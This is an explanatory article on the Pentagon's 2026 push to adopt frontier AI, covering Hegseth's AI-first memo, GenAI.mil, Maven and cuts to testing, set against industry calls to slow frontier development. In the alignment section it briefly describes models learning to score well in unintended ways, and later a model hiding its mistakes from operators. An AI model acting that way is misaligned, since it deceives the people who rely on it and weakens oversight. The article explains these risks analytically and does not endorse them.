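# Military AI acceleration and the calls to slow frontier AI development

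## Frontier AI, military AI and how they came to use the same models

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build these models and sell the same ones to programmers, offices and governments. Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from paperwork and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. Ten years ago, a military AI project usually meant software for one narrow job, such as finding vehicles in drone video. Today, clerks, analysts and planners in the US armed forces use versions of the same commercial models that civilians use.

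In January 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) decided to speed this up. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole organisation to become an "AI-first" force, with the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Eight months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected the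 idea on 23 September, calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, according to MeriTalk.

### Three decisions

Hegseth and Amodei were writing about different things. Public debate tends to treat three decisions as one: building more capable models, adopting existing models in the armed forces, and delegating the use of force to machines. Different people make these decisions, and a person can favour speed in one and restraint in another.

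AI companies decide about building, each time they commit computing power to training a new model. Calls to slow frontier AI aim at this decision. Some of them ask for a pause, a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. Others ask for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The furthest-reaching proposals would ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", in two words, as its official label for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

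The argument for slowing frontier AI development rests mostly on two ideas, alignment and recursive self-improvement. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it directly. They reward results that score well, and a model can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, capabilities may grow faster than people can test and correct the models. Amodei believes this process has driven a sharp acceleration since roughly the summer of 2026.

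Defence ministries make decisions about adoption when they sign contracts and connect models to their networks and data. Most military AI programmes are adoption programmes. The largest is the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which gives its staff access to commercial models. Stanley said at an event covered by MeriTalk that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform opened, and that up to 2 million a week now use it. That growth came from giving staff models that companies had already built. In June 2026 President Trump directed the intelligence community and other national security agencies to speed up their use of AI as well (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

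Commanders and the governments that write their rules decide on delegation, meaning whether a machine may select and attack a target without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has sought a ban on such weapons since 2013. The Pentagon says it has not delegated this decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, adding that AI "is not making lethal decisions".

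These decisions affect one another. Since the Pentagon wants every new model soon after its release, slowing frontier development would also slow military upgrades. Stanley's objection has force because, if American companies held back and Chinese companies did not, the US armed forces would eventually be buying from the weaker side. Adopting AI can also gradually turn into delegating decisions to it. A decision support system is software that sorts information and recommends actions, such as targets, to a person who formally makes the decision. How much that person really decides depends on how much time and information they have. Even so, a government could slow the training of new models while installing existing ones throughout its army, and an army could use them for contracts and logistics while forbidding any machine to choose a target.

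### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

The Pentagon's work with the large technology companies on AI goes back to Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to label training data, obtain algorithms that detect and classify objects and alert an analyst, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in "sprints" of 90 days. Work wrote that the department had to "move much faster" to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries, a reason that recurs in later documents.

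Maven's technology was modest by present standards. According to a 2017 Department of Defense account, its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. In the same account, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger package of software and hardware. Such a system could mark an object from its list in a video frame, but it could not summarise a report, write code or suggest a plan. It was fielded quickly, however. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Maven had started with six people and that its technology was already in use against ISIS, whereas most defence programmes take years or even decades to reach the battlefield.

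In September 2017, Google signed a contract to let the Pentagon use its AI tools on drone footage, and many of its employees objected when they learned of it. Castelino (2018) reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that about 4,000 of them signed a letter in April 2018 stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", a dozen resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

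A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles stating that Google would not pursue technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" or surveillance that violates international norms. The post allowed other work with armed forces. The protest was about the military's adoption of AI, but protesters also feared that decisions would be delegated to machines. Maven only helped analysts find objects, but Castelino warned that such work could help make fully autonomous drone strikes possible. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, where by the campaign's count 26 states wanted a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law.

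After Google left the programme, other contractors took over, chiefly Palantir. Maven grew from a video tool into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and supports targeting.

### The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles of its own. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had spent 15 months on them, and they apply in combat and outside it. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) gives their wording, which in short is this:

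- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
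- Governable: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, presented the principles as a source of strength, saying that the nation that successfully implements AI principles will lead in AI for many years.

The principle of reliability suits a detector with 38 classes of objects, since testers can count how often it misses each one. A general-purpose model has no closed list of uses, so it is much less clear what testing "within those defined uses" would involve. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, as saying in November 2023 that most of the AI on offer was not yet technically mature enough to comply with the principles. At that point the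 principles were still slowing adoption, at least according to the leadership.

The Pentagon's AI principles have less weight now. The January 2026 strategy does not mention ethical use (Defense One, 2026). *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy engineering officer (Courtney, 2026), calls the strategy a complete shift "from principles to timelines". The six "tenets" of responsible AI, guidance from 2021 that grew out of the principles, are still in place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has looked at how far Pentagon teams follow them.

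KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises findings that the GAO published on 14 October 2026. The auditors questioned ten officials, each involved in one AI project. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. But four said that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The staffing figure is perhaps more telling, because the GAO does not expect it to improve. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets are based on a memo, which does not have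 the force of a department instruction.

### The pause debate of 2023

The first prominent call to slow frontier AI came in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signers, but the laboratories did not pause.

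On 24 May 2023, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected calls to pause AI development. Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, reports that Sherman told a geospatial intelligence conference that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", and that his answer for the Pentagon and the intelligence community was "No". He argued that a pause risked handing leadership in AI to China or Russia, and that the United States could develop the technology responsibly and in keeping with its democratic values.

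The letter, however, had asked companies to stop training the very largest models, not armed forces to give up the AI they already had. The GAO had counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon as of early 2021, and the examples in Demarest's article are navigation and targeting for a future Army vehicle, and maintenance and supply planning. Such work could have continued during a six-month pause in frontier training. Sherman's argument applied better to the longer term, when military systems would come to depend on frontier models, than to 2023, when they barely did.

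On 30 May, six days after Sherman's speech, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers signed it. It includes no proposed measures, which helps to explain how the heads of competing companies could sign it and continue training models. Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

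### Companies drop their bans on military work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January the company rewrote the page and removed both phrases. The new text still forbade customers to use its service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer banned military use in general. When The Intercept asked about the change, a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted universal principles that are easy to remember, and that some national security work suited its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

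Critics thought the new wording conceded more than this. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the emphasis had moved from safety to legality, and much of warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it didn't build weapons in the narrow sense. She found that distinction disingenuous, since command and control systems are part of what makes a weapon work. The old ban may have been weaker than it seemed, though. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and some US military personnel already appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Reports that the company was working on software for the Pentagon appeared within about a week of the change, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to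 the U.S. military* (2024).

Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it deleted its 2018 promises about weapons and surveillance. In a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should together build AI that "supports national security". This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if AI is going to matter in war whatever Google does, a refusal by Google leaves democratic armies with worse tools and restrains nobody else. It supports working with the Pentagon in general, but it does not show why a company should also give up its specific limits, such as the one on surveillance that violates international norms.

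### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract allows the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but does not commit it to spending that much. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows for combat, intelligence and administration, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The office described its approach as "commercial-first", meaning that the Pentagon would adapt what the market offered.

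The same announcement lists the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone video project, among the places where military staff could already use such models. Google's staff had forced the company out of that project in 2018 over software that recognised objects. Seven years later, general-purpose language models were running in its successor, and Google was again a Pentagon AI contractor.

The leaders of all four contractors backed a slower pace of frontier AI development in September 2026. Anthropic has since lost its place, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. The Pentagon has made the speed of its modernisation depend on the other three, even though their leaders say the technology is moving too fast.

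## How the Pentagon's programme speeds up military AI

Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, which he presented three days later at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Two companion memos went out with it. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, one restructures the Pentagon's main data platform. The other makes the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, the single chief technology officer for the Pentagon's innovation offices.

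The Biden administration's 2023 strategy also favoured rapid adoption of commercial models, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* points out. Hegseth added named projects, deadlines and officials with the power to set aside rules that slow the work. He argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and "therefore speed wins".

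### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Hegseth chose seven Pace-Setting Projects to set the speed for the rest of the department. The Department of War memorandum describes each in a line or two, which in plainer words come to this:

| Project | Area | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | New ways of fighting with and against AI, which elite units and technology companies try out together |
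| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents that support commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better and faster simulation, to stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | A path from technical intelligence to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence that adapts continually instead of relying on fixed deployments |
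| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Leading commercial models for all three million staff, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A standard way to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

Outsiders can check some of these aims more easily than others. GenAI.mil has a measurable target of three million people, but it is hard to say what would count as failure for Project Grant, which is supposed to produce "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Open Arsenal's "hours" presumably refers to software, such as an update that lets a sensor recognise a new enemy radar, because missiles cannot be built that quickly.

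Each project has one accountable leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation and demonstrates progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Each project had six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users taking part. Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ranks these "by speed and impact".

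The Pentagon also uses funding to apply pressure. It is to base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems face a budget review. A commander who doubts that a tool is ready therefore has a financial reason to use it anyway.

### What the projects had shown by July 2026

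Swarm Forge produced the most visible demonstration on 8 January, one day before the date on the memo. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. A single operator commanded the drones, and one drone guided the others to their targets. The event showed that drones of different makes could attack together over one network. It is weak evidence about AI, because the Pentagon official did not specify whether AI had played a part when DefenseScoop asked.

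A larger Swarm Forge event followed at the same camp in June. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon received 133 applications and chose 25 companies. One of them, Lockheed Martin, later wrote that its software successfully controlled both attacking and defending swarms there. The company was describing its own product and gave no figures for hits or failures.

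The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June too, in partnership with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* explains that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use what they find to give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the underlying technology. The Pentagon says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and promises rigorous testing, but the announcement contains no results. Even if a human makes every decision, much depends on which options the software presents or leaves out.

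Ender's Foundry seems to have been further behind. DARPA is carrying it out through a programme called *DISCORD*, which is to combine live sensor data with simulation and generate a varied set of tactics for commanders. DARPA invited proposals on 15 May and stopped accepting them on 9 July, the day the first demonstrations were due. Other parts of the project may have been more advanced. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Ender's Foundry was a simulation environment that already drew on data from live exercises.

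The intelligence projects have the least public information available. Stanley testified that Open Arsenal and Project Grant remove barriers between military data and intelligence agencies' data, which are held under different bodies of law. In mid-June the CDAO supported a four-day hackathon in San Diego, where troops and software companies built tools for Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. *Agent Network*, a summer 2026 overview from the trade group Potomac Officers Club, gives the official aims of Open Arsenal, Project Grant and Ender's Foundry but no results for any of them.

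Secrecy may explain part of this. The memo has a classified annex, and Stanley offered to brief members of the subcommittee on each project in more detail. Still, the monthly reports go to two senior officials who both want the projects to succeed, and the public cannot tell which of the seven met the deadline.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered the CDAO to arrange with vendors to put the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The rule makes sense if models improve quickly, because a military that takes two years to install software would be using models the public had already replaced.

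The main obstacle is the authorization to operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Courtney found that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to grant it. In the Army, approval for an office network does not carry over to devices in the field, so the same product needs a second assessment. Stanley said in September that an approval can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon was reviewing the process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The article also reports that the department is trying out AI agents that do some of the compliance paperwork.

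An early test of the new pace went badly. In his January speech, summarised in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth announced that xAI's model Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff got access to it on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The 30-day rule applies to new versions of models, and updates may go faster once a vendor is inside the system, but a wait of more than seven months for a model the secretary himself had announced suggests that 30 days is still an aspiration.

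It is also unclear how much testing can be done in a month. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires the government to use test data that are independent of the contractor's training data. Each service sets its own standard of proof, and Courtney found no joint one, so the Navy can start testing from scratch without looking at the Air Force's results. Without a common certificate, the easiest way to meet the deadline is to test less. Courtney recommends one that all services would accept, which would save time without lowering the standard.

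### Data, barriers and contract terms

The second rule requires anyone who refuses a data request from the CDAO to justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The under secretary can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The CDAO may also order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Components had 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, a duty that dates from a 2021 memo.

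The data orders address a real problem. Hegseth complained in his speech that too much data sits in separate programmes where nobody else can see it, and called hoarding data a national security risk. Courtney considers the orders among the strongest parts of the strategy, but notes that finding data is not enough. When two services label their data differently, neither can readily use the other's to retrain or check a model. Wider access also creates a security risk. The old habit of refusing access wasted a great deal of information, but it limited how much one careless or disloyal user could take.

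Under the third rule, a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules that the Pentagon set for itself and no law requires. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He told his audience in Texas that "we are blowing up these barriers" and that the Pentagon would treat them as operational risks.

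Some of those barriers surely deserve to be removed. Large organisations accumulate outdated requirements, and a board with real authority can remove them faster than rewriting every manual would. But the board's power to waive a requirement depends on the requirement's legal form, not its usefulness. The testing manual and the tenets of responsible AI are both internal policy, so the board could presumably waive either. It cannot waive the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed a few weeks before the memo. According to Courtney, the act requires a policy on the security and governance of AI within 180 days and, by June 2026, a team to develop standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of AI models.

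The last rule gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The term removes the vendor's conditions, leaving the law and the Pentagon's own policies as the only limits on use. This demand led to the break with Anthropic. Holland & Knight expect the term to create tension with the safety rules that companies apply to their other customers.

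Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" within 90 days and made them another primary criterion for buying. The memo's two primary criteria are therefore how soon a new model can be in service and whether it answers without ideological "tuning", and reliability is not one of them.

### The sentence about imperfect alignment

In the memo's passage on speed, Hegseth asks the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. In a memo about AI, the word most naturally has its technical meaning, which concerns how models behave. But officials also use it to mean agreement among offices, and the surrounding sentences are about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates. Hegseth may only have meant that nobody should wait until every department agrees. Courtney discusses the sentence as part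 of the memo's effect on the Pentagon's culture, which would fit either meaning.

If Hegseth did mean the behaviour of models, there is a good case for what he wrote. No developer can supply a perfectly aligned model, so an army that insists on one will wait indefinitely. Armed forces routinely use imperfect equipment because going without it also leads to deaths. A logistics officer whose software is right nine times in ten may still do better than one using a spreadsheet, provided that someone catches the errors.

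Hegseth's sentence covers every use and every degree of imperfection. A model that invents a detail in a travel form wastes a few hours, but the same fault in a list of proposed targets can kill the wrong people. "Imperfect" could describe a model that is sometimes careless or one that hides its mistakes from its operators. A defect in a shared model also reaches every office that uses it at once, whereas a defective batch of ammunition affects only the units that receive it. Hegseth may be right about paperwork and wrong about targeting, but he offers no method for telling when the risks of imperfect alignment outweigh the risks of moving slowly. He orders monthly metrics for speed but none for alignment.

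### Fewer people to do the testing

The memo's treatment of testing may matter more in practice than its silence on ethics, which attracted attention at the time. The memo mentions formal test and evaluation only in its list of blockers. Hegseth sets no minimum standard that a model must meet before troops use it, and no condition under which a project should stop. He neither repeats nor withdraws the Pentagon's earlier policy on human control of weapons, and Defense One thought this could lead commanders to interpret the policy differently. In his speech, he redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law.

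By then the Pentagon had already cut the staff of its independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office oversees the testing of major weapons, advises the leadership on whether they work, and wrote the manual on testing AI-enabled systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

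Accounts put the cut at either about half of the 94 people then working at the office or about three quarters of its 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 30 remained. Congress gave the office 60 days after the 2026 appropriations law was enacted to report how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. The office had still not delivered the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

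GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The loss of senior civilians also weakened the office. According to a GAO passage in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), they had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

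In August 2026 the office's annual reports, which it must publish by law, disappeared from its public website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since AI makes it easy to combine scattered documents, but it is less convincing for old reports that had been online for years, which any serious adversary will have copied.

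Most of DOT&E's work concerns ships, aircraft and missiles, so the cuts do not prove that the chatbots on GenAI.mil go untested. The CDAO has its own test team, which Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy for intelligence, praised in April for working "tirelessly" on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. But that team belongs to the office whose job is to deliver AI quickly, whereas DOT&E exists to give a second opinion. Congress has also left a gap in DOT&E's formal mandate, which does not cover the middle tier of acquisition, a route that many of the Pentagon's faster programmes use. The GAO asked lawmakers to consider whether to add it.

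The CDAO's office for responsible AI is struggling too. Besides the vacancies the GAO reported in October, The Vanguard USA's *GAO* lists 29 of 64 planned measures as incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations on staffing and a charter for the council, but officials said they were unlikely to hire anyone while the CDAO was being restructured.

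### GenAI.mil and the agreements of May 2026

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. The Pentagon also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. Since the end of August, staff have been able to choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for work with sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT is for working on documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can also build agents for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

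Use of the platform has grown quickly. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million people who had used it by 1 May 2026, and Stanley gave a figure of 1.7 million around the start of July. His September figure of up to 2 million users a week would be about two thirds of the staff.

Officials often illustrate the benefits with paperwork. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying that AI could cut the staff time needed for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the possible saving is large. However, Michael was describing what a model could do, not a measured average. The time saved is also only a gain if the draft is accurate, because Congress relies on these reports to oversee the department.

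On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon extended the programme to its classified networks. That morning it announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle became the eighth a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that the companies supply their technology for "lawful operational use", a phrase similar to the one in Hegseth's memo. The models are meant to combine data, help commanders understand a situation and support their decisions.

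The Pentagon signed with eight companies at once to avoid depending on any one of them. This is sensible after the loss of Anthropic, but it also weakens the bargaining position of any company that wants to keep limits on how its AI is used, because the Pentagon can turn to the other seven. The announcement of 1 May does not describe any specific task, and in July the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) criticised the Pentagon for not telling Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

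### From AI office to Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon has renamed and moved the office in charge of this work. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared the move would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, its second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office concentrate on delivery and "move much more quickly".

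In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its frontier AI organization the Super Intelligence Office, in line with the government's new label for AI. Stanley said that existing programmes would continue without interruption. But the office's redesigned website lists only two officials, Stanley and Mapes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon would not say who runs Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and targeting. Hegseth's strategy relies on single accountable leaders, which is less useful to Congress and the troops if the leaders' names are secret.

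Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the officials planning it had received near-term deadlines. The proposal goes beyond office software and decision support to an organisation built around autonomous systems.

### Money and computing power

The Pentagon proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for fiscal 2027, including $350 billion it sought through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. In June, key members of Congress were wavering on the $350 billion, according to the newsletter defenseacquisition. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* found that agencies across the government were maintaining or expanding AI spending in several areas.

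These totals are a poor guide to spending on AI and autonomy. Hegseth's memo draws on the services' own programmes, money from the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a reserve that the leadership can direct to urgent work. Some of the projects are classified. A full figure would have to include all of these, and would still leave out the private investment that the strategy depends on. Stanley told Congress that companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that his office should use this investment instead of trying to match it.

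The Pentagon plans to build some infrastructure itself. Stanley described an "AI Arsenal" with three levels: national computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, regional centres of at least 10 megawatts, and mobile units of up to one megawatt that can go to the front. The regional centres are to adapt existing models to local needs, such as dialects or types of enemy equipment. The national centres are to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. If that happens, the Pentagon will build frontier AI as well as adopt it, and a general limit on training would apply to the department directly.

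### What usage and speed say about military value

The growth of GenAI.mil shows that the Pentagon can give most of its staff access to new software within a year. That is an achievement for an organisation of this size, and probably a precondition for anything more ambitious. The growth also suggests that many people find the tools useful, since few would return every week if the tools never helped them.

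The counts are less reliable than they look. The figure of 80,000 earlier users is Stanley's estimate of everyone in the department who used AI of any kind. The spring figures cover everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil, while the September figure covers only weekly users. The reported number of agents fell from "hundreds of thousands" on 1 May to over 60,000 in Stanley's testimony two weeks later, then rose to more than 100,000 in July. Officials were probably counting different things, such as agents ever created and agents in service. Stanley also testified that a little over 30,000 people had been trained by May, about one in 40 of the platform's users at the time.

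A count of users does not show whether the answers were right or whether the work was worth doing. A model can help an office write twice as many memos even if no one needs them. The link between usage and funding makes the count harder to interpret, because offices that want to keep a tool have a reason to log in. Speed of deployment is a similarly weak measure, because a bad model can be deployed as quickly as a good one.

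Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which would be more informative. The Pentagon could compare how many aircraft are ready to fly before and after it adopts a maintenance tool, or give the same planning problem to one staff with AI and one without, and count each staff's errors. Hegseth's threat to review the budgets of exercises without AI discourages the second comparison, although a single exercise could include both staffs.

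## What the models do in military operations, and what tests show

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for combat, is a decision support system that the contractor Palantir builds by combining its own software with AI models made by others. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026. After the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February, the number rose to more than 100,000.

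### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

Before Maven, targeting staff copied information by hand between separate programs. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a presentation in which Stanley counted eight or nine of them. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven puts the data on one map, where users can follow a target from the first detection to the aftermath of a strike.

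The process starts with sensor data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. Live data appears on the same map as data that is years old.

A computer-vision model then finds the launcher in an image and draws a yellow box around it. The software also gives each detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. An analyst is supposed to check the label. Lawfare, drawing on Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. During one raid, however, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

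Language models help military staff make sense of large numbers of detections and reports. An officer can ask in ordinary English what has moved near a warehouse this week. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that a language model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, help interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Errors are harder to see in this work than in object detection. An analyst who looks at an image can notice a box around the wrong object, but if a summary omits the only report that people now live in the warehouse, the officer has no sign that anything is missing.

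Once someone formally nominates the launcher as a target, an algorithm lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as flying time, distance and fuel. The ranking helps the officer choose how to strike, but it is based on the assumption that the object is a launcher and that nobody else is nearby.

An officer then authorises the strike or sends the package to someone more senior. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes the older procedure around this decision. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for up to two days ahead. Maven compresses some of these stages, so fewer people may look at a target before the commander does.

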